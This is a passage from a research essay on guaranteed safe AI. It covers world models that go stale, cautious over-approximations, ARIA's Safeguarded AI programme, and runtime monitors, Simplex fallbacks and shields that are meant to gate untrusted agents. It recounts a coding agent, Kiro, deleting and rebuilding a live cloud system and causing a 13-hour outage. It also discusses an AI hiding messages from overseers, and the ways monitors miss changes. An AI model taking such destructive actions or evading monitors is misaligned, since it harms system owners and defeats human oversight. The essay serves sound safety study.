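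The theorem bounds the error in each probability $P$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of steps in the goals. Here $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short: its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Take $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$. For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the bound is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could be this capable and treat the event as impossible, and rare events are often the ones that matter for safety.

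The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, which is the assumption in doubt here, and that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the second assumption. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have a model.

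A gate also needs a different model from the one an agent needs. Lu and colleagues observe that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to their goals. A delivery robot can reach every address on time without an accurate model of how its wheels injure people's feet, but a gate meant to prevent those injuries needs one. Lu and colleagues offer a way to certify an agent's model one piece at a time, but their main algorithm takes as input the true probability, which someone must already know.

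The reply does rebut the claim that the world is too complex for any useful model, but it can't show that a particular gate has a good one. The only accurate model may be inside the untrusted agent, while the gate still uses figures from the day it was deployed.

### Can AI repair models as fast as it breaks them?

AI can also help people find and fix a model's errors. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot-arm planner trained on a frozen world model. The model sometimes predicted that a grasp would pick up a cube when it had missed, and better search couldn't correct this. The researchers ran the planner, collected its failures, and retrained both the model and the planner on them. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent after one round with one model, and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent after two rounds with another. The paper doesn't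 establish when the planner would start exploiting the model's errors again.

This worked because the failures were visible and a missed cube does no harm. The operators of a gate on a DNA synthesiser cannot collect failures in the same way, so they would have to find errors before anyone acted on them. *Goodhart in the Planner* suggests testing the model on plans an optimiser proposes, since the model may look fine on ordinary test cases.

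Many of the specifications the model wrote itself failed the audit by Ma and colleagues, so AI may be more useful for finding disagreements between specifications than for writing rules alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could produce cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. Experts can judge such cases more easily than they can judge a formula.

Faster repair helps only if people install the repairs. Suppose one assumption fails each year and engineers take 36 days to fix it. The gate is then unsafe about 10 percent of the time. If AI makes failures ten times as frequent and repairs ten times as fast, the figure stays at about 10 percent. A fixed verifier is exposed to the more frequent failures but is never repaired, so after the first failure it stays wrong for as long as people use it.

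### Gates that need to know very little

The most dependable reply is that a gate with a narrow task does not need a model of everything. Dalrymple and colleagues list modest tasks, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's gate could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without a theory of how molecules cause disease.

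A narrow rule can also stop some of agents' strange plans. Tan recounts that in late 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had access to a live cloud system and dealt with a routine problem by deleting and rebuilding the system. One of Amazon's services was down for 13 hours. A gate that required a person's approval before an agent could delete a live system would have prevented this, even if the gate's designers knew nothing about who depended on that system.

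This reply holds if the agent has no way around the gate and nobody treats a narrow guarantee as a broad one. The list of pathogens will go stale when somebody discovers or designs a new pathogen, and the synthesiser will then make it with a valid proof that it is not on the list. A narrow gate could protect the shop's database only by limiting the agent to a few systems whose owners have agreed to tell the operator about changes. The operator could then keep track of the assumptions, but the agent would be much less general.

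## Can a cautious world model leave enough room for change?

A small model can be enough for a gate with a narrow task, but people also want gates for power grids, supply chains and laboratories, where the model has to cover things that change. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that such a model doesn't have to be exact.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives an example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Suppose a model contains only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50. That claim is correct at both 20 and 45, so the temperature can change a lot before the model goes stale. Ammann calls a model sound if every claim in it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs a sound model, but not a complete one.

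### Sound rather than exact

Let $B$ be the set of everything that can really happen, $M$ the set of everything the model allows, and $S$ the set of everything the specification accepts. The model is an over-approximation if $B$ lies inside $M$. If the verifier then proves that $M$ lies inside $S$, we have

$$B\subseteq M\subseteq S,$$

so everything that can really happen is acceptable. When the world changes, $B$ changes too. The guarantee survives as long as the new $B$ still fits inside $M$, so the extra possibilities in a cautious model are room for change.

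Modellers can be cautious about events as well as quantities. A nondeterministic model lists several possible events without assigning them probabilities. For example, the car ahead may brake, accelerate or hold its speed, and the proof has to cover all three, however unlikely any of them is.

Imprecise probability is a compromise in which the model gives a range of probabilities. Suppose a pump has between a 0.1 and 0.3 percent chance of failing on any given day, whatever happened on earlier days. The verifier has to assume the worst case, 0.3 percent, so it can guarantee only a 91 percent chance of 30 days without a failure, even if the true chance is 97 percent. But the guarantee still holds if a pump that starts at 0.1 percent becomes up to three times as likely to fail.

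The verifier proves only that $M$ lies inside $S$. Whether $B$ lies inside $M$ is a matter of fidelity. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the guarantees will therefore only ever apply to a simplified picture of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, similarly argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposal hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

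Ammann accepts that no model is perfect. A cautious model still has to get its bounds right, but bounds are easier to establish than exact values. For example, a mechanic can much more easily show that a vehicle's brakes provide at least 3 m/s² of deceleration than exactly 5 m/s², and the first claim will stay true for longer.

### The price of caution

The vehicle with worn brakes shows what this costs. With a gap of $d$, a reaction time of $\tau$ and an assumed deceleration of $b$, the highest speed that the gate can approve is

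$$v=b\left(\sqrt{\tau^2+\frac{2d}{b}}-\tau\right).$$

For a gap of 16 m and a reaction time of half a second, the results are as follows.

| Assumed deceleration | Highest approved speed | Time to cover 1 km at that speed | Change that the model leaves room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10.4 m/s | 96 seconds | None, if new brakes give just 5 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 8.4 m/s | 119 seconds | Brakes that have worn down to 3.5 m/s² |
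| 1 m/s² | 5.2 m/s | 193 seconds | Ice |
| 0.1 m/s² | 1.7 m/s | 575 seconds | Total brake failure on a level road, where only the tyres' rolling resistance slows the vehicle |
| 0 | 0 | Never | A vehicle that cannot slow down at all |

The first step slows the vehicle by a fairly modest 19 percent, and its brakes can then lose 40 percent of their force before an approval is wrong. To allow for ice, the vehicle has to drive at half speed all year, and its owner may well be tempted to switch the gate off in summer. Under a model that allows for every possible change, the vehicle could not move at all.

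A margin can also cover changes that nobody thought of. On a hill that falls one metre in every ten, new brakes still give 4 m/s², so a gate designed for 3 m/s² is safe there even if its designers never considered slopes. However, several changes together can use up the margin. Brakes that have worn down to 3.5 m/s² give only 2.5 m/s² on the same hill, and the vehicle needs more than 18 m to stop from 8.4 m/s. The margin doesn't help when a change acts through another quantity, such as when an obstacle starts to move towards the vehicle.

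Engineers can recover some speed by making the assumption depend on conditions. The gate might assume 1 m/s² when the air is close to freezing and 3 m/s² otherwise. It then relies on a thermometer and on a rule about when roads are icy, and that rule fails if ice lingers in the shade after the air warms.

Another option is to physically enforce the assumption. If a mechanical limiter holds the vehicle to 5 m/s, the modeller doesn't have to predict how fast it might go. The limiter can break too, but a mechanic can test it. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has limits in principle, and looks to physically enforced bounds as well.

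The further ahead a cautious gate has to check, the more actions it must block. Suppose a car on a motorway can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, its possible positions span 5.5 m. After three seconds they span about 50 m, so a gate could safely approve little nearby. This is a good reason to take seriously Dickson's prediction that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that they may, but answers that a short guarantee can be enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over in time.

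The verifier's arithmetic can widen the range further. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x-x$ is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two $x$'s as unrelated will compute a range of −1 to 1. Better provers avoid this by tracking how quantities depend on each other, which takes more computation. They can't narrow the motorway range in the same way, because its width comes from what the other driver might actually do.

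### How the six levels of world model would age

Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if people managed to build it. They don't rate how long each kind would last, so the last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | World model | What can go stale if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI | Anything the data took for granted, and nobody has a list |
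| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Its predictions. People may notice an error but cannot trace it to an assumption |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many causal models and gives each a probability | The probabilities, and the range of theories it can generate |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Particular assumptions, which an expert can find and replace |
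| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Facts about the present state of things |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

At the lower levels, a stale model may show no sign of being stale. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. The Level 2 system should do better, because it can spread probability over several theories and adjust it as data arrive. If the operators stop it from learning, though, its probabilities will reflect only the data it had by then. People can check whether such a system assigns enough probability to published scientific models, but this only compares it with what scientists knew at the time.

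Level 4 needs a definition of a sound simplification. Roughly, every step the detailed system can take must match a step the simplified one allows. A detailed model of a brake would include the thickness and temperature of the pads and the grip of the tyres. The simplified model has only the speed, the gap and the rule that deceleration is at least 3 m/s². To prove it sound, an engineer would have to show from physics that the brake gives at least that deceleration in every state it can be in.

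A worn-out pad is one of those states, and it doesn't give that much, so the engineer has to add a premise, such as a minimum thickness. That premise will go stale, even though the laws behind the proof never will. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

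A Level 5 guarantee has no world model to go stale, but it covers very little. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier without a world model can reason about inputs and outputs, but not about outcomes. For example, it can prove that a program controlling a vehicle never outputs a speed above 5 m/s, because this depends only on the program. It cannot prove in the same way that the vehicle never hits anything, because in some possible worlds the brakes fail.

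A gate can combine a rigorous model of its own sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. If safety depends on both, the guarantee holds only while the weaker model remains valid.

### Is known physics enough?

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for deriving proofs. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, disagreed in an online discussion of Dickson's essay. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. The theory has held up in experiments at energies up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. It doesn't cover black holes or the early universe, but a gate on a factory doesn't need to account for those.

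One critic replied that nobody can calculate what this theory implies for most everyday things. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibre and friction, and measurements help them choose. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen an experiment on ice would have no idea how water freezes under high pressure. Another participant defended Omohundro at length on the physics but said he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

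Omohundro also had an answer to the worry that complex systems are too hard to simulate, which is that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a weight of mass $m$ that swings on a spring of stiffness $k$ without friction. Its energy,

$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2+\tfrac12 kx^2,$$

never changes, so its distance $x$ from the centre can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. This limit holds forever, and nobody has to work out where the weight will be at any moment. It is an over-approximation at its best, because it is simple, sound and not at all wasteful. Critics answered that neat shortcuts of this kind are unlikely to exist for a brain or a large neural network.

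For a fixed verifier, a change in the spring matters more than the size of the system. Metal fatigue can lower the spring's stiffness $k$, and the weight may then swing further than the old limit allows. The model's assumptions about particular objects like this spring can go stale, but its laws of physics do not, and Omohundro is probably right that known physics covers everything a gate will meet. He also warned that an adversary who tampers with the manufacture of steel beams can invalidate a mechanical engineer's assumptions about them, and he wanted systems that people can update with new knowledge.

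### Cells and viruses

Dickson's main example is a new virus. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what it will do to a person, a verifier would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

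Ammann replies that this would be necessary to predict how often a patient will cough, but not to guarantee that a virus won't infect anyone. For that, a verifier could model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no viral protein can help the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect people. Ammann admits that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

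This is a good answer to the demand for a whole simulated body, and its drawbacks are stated clearly. It still needs a complete list of surface proteins and a reliable model of how they bind. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biologists know enough for this, since they are still finding RNA in the human body whose function they can't explain. The test also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin or a wheat disease could pass it and still do great harm.

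In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and for synthesis machines to make nothing else. This is much simpler than having the machines prove each sequence safe for humans, which is what Hatfield-Dodds thought they wanted.

A list of permitted sequences ages better than a list of forbidden pathogens, because a machine that follows it will refuse to make a newly designed pathogen. The machine will also refuse to make a new vaccine until the board has met. It can still become unsafe if somebody finds a way to combine permitted sequences into something dangerous, but most changes in the world will make the machine less useful rather than less safe.

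### Can a model put limits on people?

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which would contain a set of ways each person might behave. The proof would have to cover all of them.

Sound limits of this kind do exist for how fast people can move. No sprinter has run much faster than 12.4 m/s, so a gate could use that as the maximum speed of a pedestrian. But a vehicle with new brakes takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, and someone running at 12.4 m/s covers 31 m in that time. The vehicle would have to slow down whenever anyone was within 31 m of its path, which is nearly always the case on a city street. Lowering the assumed maximum to 2 m/s reduces the distance to 5 m, but people exceed that speed whenever they run.

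Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. Ammann thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their differences. For example, if each of a million households independently has a 10 percent chance of drawing 10 kilowatts at a given moment, their total draw will be close to 1 gigawatt and will practically never exceed 1.02 gigawatts.

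This limit is tight enough to be useful, but it holds only if households act independently. If they all install an app that charges their cars when electricity is cheapest, demand could approach 10 gigawatts at that moment. A model that allowed for this would be sound whatever people did, but it would require a grid ten times as large. The grid that the statistical model requires is affordable, but that model could go stale within months if such an app became popular.

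Limits on what people might believe, or be talked into, are much harder to find. One reader of Ammann's essay asked how anybody could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another pieced together an answer from Ammann's proposal for stopping an AI from hiding messages in its work. If the AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can only give that solution or none, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. The world model could then include the assumption that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than $N$ bits, and people would use the AI no more than $N$ times.

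The same reader pointed out that nobody knows a safe value for $N$, which probably depends on how quickly the bits arrive. The AI could also leak information through how long it takes to answer. Even if these problems were solved, the limit would rule out most of what people use AI for, since a short email carries hundreds of bits. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots, and recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

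In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being empty. This is too strong as a general statement. The braking model that assumes 3 m/s² is sound for a well-maintained vehicle on dry, fairly level roads, and it still lets the vehicle move at a reasonable speed. But the criticism is fair for models of human psychology, given the current state of knowledge.

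Hatfield-Dodds had a better objection, which is that advocates of these methods talk about well-understood, closed settings when they discuss feasibility, but about the dangers of AI in general when they discuss why the methods matter. Ammann replies to this kind of criticism that many narrow gates could together cover a wide range of settings, and that protecting power grids and water supplies would make other AI disasters less damaging. That is a reasonable case for building gates, but it gives up on a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

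### Attempts to demonstrate it

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers trained it in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it learned to beat most human players. But Ammann notes that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's errors, so although the simulation is a good approximation, nobody has shown that it is a sound over-approximation.

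In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 on a much smaller demonstration, a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. The lock is a good test because it is about as simple and closed as a physical device can be, but the proof still has to cover tools that nobody has invented. An arbiter will judge whether the proof defines "picking" adequately.

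The largest attempt at a demonstration has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed and first led it, and Ammann now directs it. It began with teams of theorists, who were asked to create mathematical languages in which people could "soundly over approximate" many kinds of systems. By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 of these projects, seven closed and 15 active.

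Other teams were meant to apply the idea to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for ten teams in a first phase and £8.4 million for a second phase about a year later. The second phase would have directly tested whether cautious models work outside a computer, but in 2026 ARIA cancelled it and redirected the applications work towards cybersecurity.

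ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gates rather than through a general chat service. According to ARIA, AI then advanced faster than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gates had become less likely. ARIA therefore now aims to make society more resilient, though it still hopes to return to cyber-physical systems as the programme's tools mature. It does not list any failure of world models among its reasons for the change.

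ARIA had already made a separate cut in November 2025, cancelling an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof.

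The first-phase teams were allowed to finish, and two have described their work. ARIA reports that SAILS, a team working on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and picked out the most promising uses. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a method the Oxford team developed for coordinating large numbers of flexible devices on the electricity grid while allowing for uncertainty and the limits of the network. This groundwork is useful, but to find out how long a cautious model lasts, somebody would have to leave one unchanged for months or years and record each time real events fell outside it.

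ARIA is funding cybersecurity teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, under threat models they must state clearly. A separate team then attacks each system. These attacks may well expose assumptions that were wrong from the start, but eight weeks is a short time for a correct assumption to become outdated.

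## Can a system notice that its model no longer fits, and stop safely?

A cautious model allows for some change, but the world can change by more than the model allows without anyone noticing. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a runtime monitor to compare observations with the model, and a simpler fallback controller to take over when the two disagree. For the vehicle with worn brakes, a monitor could measure its actual deceleration and raise an alarm if it falls below 5 m/s². This protects people only if the alarm comes early enough and the fallback controller is safe.

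### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the same model that engineers used in the safety proof. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let $x$ be the amount of water in the tank, $m$ the most it can hold, and $f$ the net flow into it. A controller reads $x$ and sets $f$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may choose any flow that satisfies

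$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

The physics of the model is one line, $x'=f$, which means that the amount of water changes at the rate the controller has set.

After $t$ seconds the tank holds $x+ft$. The controller acts again before $\varepsilon$ seconds have passed, so the flow can add at most $m-x$, which proves that the tank cannot overflow.

For the monitor, Mitsch and Platzer work out whether the model could have produced a new reading $x^+$ from the previous reading $x$. A theorem prover solves the equation $x'=f$ and eliminates everything that would require a search, until only arithmetic is left:

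$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\ \wedge\ x^+=x+ft\ \wedge\ 0\le t\le\varepsilon\ \wedge\ x\ge 0\ \wedge\ x^+\ge 0.$$

The prover also proves that the model allows all steps that meet this condition, so the safety proof covers them. This work happens before the system starts, and during operation the monitor only has to put numbers into the formula.

Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and contains 99, and the controller runs every two seconds. It may let in up to 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.4. Two seconds later there should be 99.8 litres in the tank, but the sensor reports 99.9. The equation $x^+=x+ft$ fails, perhaps because a valve leaks, and the monitor raises an alarm before the tank is full. A monitor that checked only whether the tank held more than 100 litres would have stayed silent until the water was already spilling. (A practical monitor needs some tolerance, because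 $x'=f$ ignores small disturbances in the pipes.)

Mitsch and Platzer split the check according to when it can run. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a bad one. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the water behaved as the model allows. A prediction monitor checks what could happen next, assuming the real flow differs from the chosen one by no more than a stated amount. If that amount is 0.1 litres per second, it accepts a flow of 0.4 but rejects 0.5, because the tank could then reach 100.2 litres.

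These formulas use exact real numbers, which no ordinary processor can handle. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *VeriPhy* with a chain of proofs from the model to the monitor's machine code, and ran that code on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as the model allows, which the monitor checks during operation.

### Why monitor something that engineers have proved?

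Hatfield-Dodds complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem. This complaint invites the further objection that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee, so anyone who asks for a monitor seems to admit that there isn't one.

That would be a good objection to an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantee for the tank is conditional, like Jackson's $W,S\vdash R$. The proof establishes that the tank cannot overflow if the water rises at the rate the controller sets, and the monitor collects evidence about whether it does. Neither can replace the other. Without the proof, nobody would know that a flow of 0.5 litres per second is acceptable when the tank holds 99 litres and a flow of 0.6 is not. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise presents the monitor as a further layer of defence in case the model is wrong.

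Still, the objection has some force. With a monitor, the guarantee is only that the system will be safe as long as the model fits, and that otherwise an alarm will come in time for the fallback to work. The original proof does not establish the second part, which needs its own assumptions.

### Simplex and a fallback nobody has to trust

The usual arrangement of monitor and fallback is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to a verified baseline controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Checking that the next state is safe is not enough, because a moving vehicle, for example, may be in a safe position but already unable to stop in time.

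Verifying the baseline controller can be very hard for a complicated machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to avoid it. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems.) In the case of the vehicle, their method would work like this:

1. The AI proposes a speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. A backup planner adds a series of commands that should then bring the vehicle to a stop.
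3. The decision module uses the world model to predict what the whole sequence would do.
4. If the vehicle would end up stationary without hitting anything, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command.
5. If not, or if the prediction takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

A vehicle that starts with a safe sequence always has one, because the module replaces a stored sequence only with another it has checked. This holds even if the AI and the backup planner are both wrong, since neither can act without the module's approval. Ammann's reply that a short guarantee can be enough relies on this arrangement. The gate only has to show that the fallback could still recover after the next step or two.

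Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters that start on a circle and fly towards points on the opposite side. The advanced controller flew each aircraft straight across. The backup planner used neural networks based on a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The module also interfered less than the networks did. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the new method let them fly more directly and pass 1,600 feet apart.

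With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum allowed. But the decision module made its predictions with the same flight model that produced the simulated flights. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with bad controllers, but doesn't test whether it works with a bad model. If real aircraft rolled slightly more slowly than the model predicts, they would soon lose the half-foot margin, though the minimum was itself three times the distance that counts as a near collision. Mehmood and colleagues state that they assume an accurate model, and don't consider this "overly burdensome" because conventional control theory assumes the same.

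The decision module can allow for limited error. In a second experiment, with seven simulated robots, the researchers let every component of position and velocity vary by up to 0.02 units at each step. Computing all the places the robots might reach took about two milliseconds on a laptop. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and it can go stale like any other part of the model.

### Which differences deserve an alarm?

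A model can be wrong even though a conclusion proved from it is true. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a ball dropped from a height $H$ never bounces higher than $H$. The proof assumes, to keep the notation simple, that the ball loses no energy when it bounces. Every real ball does lose energy, so a monitor derived from this model immediately raises an alarm when used on one. But losing energy only makes the ball bounce lower, so the height limit still holds.

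An over-approximation that allowed any loss of energy would have avoided this alarm. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a more general solution, computing and monitoring the weakest assumptions about the environment that still guarantee the specification. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, the brakes have to provide about 4.55 m/s² if the gap is 16 m, but 2 m/s² is enough if the gap is 30 m. Brakes worn down to 3.5 m/s² should therefore cause an alarm at 16 m, but need not at 30 m.

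The system's sensors must also be able to check these assumptions, and ideally the system can explain them to a human operator. Researchers have extracted such assumptions automatically only in simple cases. The method also starts from a list of things that might matter. If the engineers have left slope out of their equations, the method can't produce an assumption about slope.

### Learning when the verified model is wrong

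Some researchers want the AI to keep working after an alarm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines a verified model with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. While the model fits, the learner may choose only among actions that the proof covers. When the monitor detects that the model no longer fits, the learner stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to situations that the model describes.

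In a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, the learner kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. But the safety proof does not cover the learner's return to conditions that fit the model. Once the model has failed, the learner is experimenting, which is risky close to another car.

Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepared for such failures in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* by starting with several models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take an action only if every remaining model permits it. When an observation contradicts a model, the learner discards that model, which usually lets it take more actions.

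Suppose the engineers don't know whether a vehicle's brakes can slow it at 5, 4 or 3 m/s², and write a model for each. With a gap of 16 m, the vehicle must at first stay at or below 8.4 m/s, the safe speed for the weakest brakes. If it then brakes hard on an empty road and measures 5 m/s², it can discard the other two models and drive at up to 10.4 m/s. One version of the algorithm chooses actions like this brake test to rule out models.

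This method deals well with uncertainty about a world that stays the same, but less well with a world that changes. If the brakes later wear down to 3 m/s², the correct model will be one that the vehicle discarded on its first day. The next measurement will contradict the only model left, and the vehicle will have none. The operators could restore the discarded models from time to time, but the vehicle would then have to slow down again until it had repeated the test. The method also needs somebody to have thought of a model that fits.

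Researchers often call a filter that blocks a learner's unsafe actions a shield. They are still developing shields, including the recovery-based ones in *RECREG* (2026).

### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can measure the brakes' performance only when the vehicle uses them. A careful driver may never need to brake harder than 2 m/s² in ordinary traffic, which both new and worn brakes can provide, so the monitor would detect no difference until the first emergency.

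In an emergency, even an immediate alarm may come too late to prevent a crash. In the crash of the vehicle with worn brakes, a monitor would correctly report the weak deceleration a fraction of a second after the brakes began to act. But the vehicle would already be braking as hard as possible, which is all the fallback does, so it would still hit the obstacle. To avoid the crash, it would have needed the order to stop a third of a second earlier.

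*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves different guarantees for bad commands and for physical events that depart from the model. The fallback can replace a bad command before it takes effect, so the system provably stays safe. The monitor can detect a physical departure only after it has happened. The theorem for this case guarantees recovery if the fallback acts from the last state that still fitted the model, but the system has already left that state by the time the sensors show the problem.

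A computer can often suspend an ordinary program and undo its last step, which makes the program easier to stop safely. An AI agent can't rely on undoing its steps when it acts on other people's systems. It can restore its own files from a copy, but it can't take back an email that someone has read or a payment that a stranger has withdrawn.

The proof of recovery also assumes that the world follows the model again once the fallback takes over. This assumption is reasonable after a brief gust of wind, but not after the brakes have worn out. The earlier ModelPlex paper states that no monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can differ from the model by any amount. In that case, switching to the fallback is only a best effort.

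### What the sensors don't show

Some changes do not show up in anything a sensor measures. When Apple's new prefetcher began to leave traces of secret data in the cache, a constant-time program still produced the right answers, so a monitor that compared its results with its specification would not have detected that an attacker could learn the key. A gate also cannot detect that somebody has secretly discovered how to forge the signatures it accepts. Monitoring works best for physical quantities such as speed and water level, which sensors measure directly and often.

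Even those measurements are inexact, so the monitor can check only whether some value within the sensor's margin of error fits the model. In an example from the later Mitsch and Platzer paper, one aircraft measures the speed of another, and the model assumes that speed is constant. Each reading is within 0.1 units of the true speed, so two successive readings can differ by up to 0.2 without contradicting the model. If the monitor compares only successive readings, it can miss a large change in speed that happens in small steps.

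To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer track every possible true value consistent with all the readings so far. Suppose the readings rise by 0.08 each time.

| Reading | True speeds consistent with this reading | True speeds consistent with all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

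Any two neighbouring readings look normal, but no constant speed can explain all four, so the monitor raises an alarm at the last one. It can do this because the model requires the speed to be constant. If the model let the other aircraft accelerate gently, the monitor would accept the same readings, which would be harmless if the safety proof also allowed for the acceleration. The method assumes that the sensor stays within its stated margin, but a sensor can drift outside that margin as it ages.

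### The cost of false alarms

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations, mostly with 100 runs of 50 steps each. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With inexact sensors, the train monitor wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the steps that were fine, and the water tank monitor wrongly flagged about 7 percent. About 6 percent of the steps that the water tank monitor accepted were violations.

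At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, a monitor that checks a train once a second raises a false alarm about every 50 seconds, which is too often to stop the train each time. The engineers could make the train stop only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, false stops then happen about once in 35 hours. However, the train also responds to a real alarm two seconds later, and at 10 m/s it travels another 20 m in that time.

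Better sensors reduce both kinds of error. With a given sensor, designers have to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept in return for an earlier warning, and the answer depends on how much harm a stop can do.

### Is stopping safe?

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could have a safe sequence of commands that steers it to the side of the road and stops it. Two incidents with driverless cars in San Francisco show how such a fallback can go wrong. Neither car company used a formal verifier as its gate, but a verified system with the same fallback would have behaved the same way.

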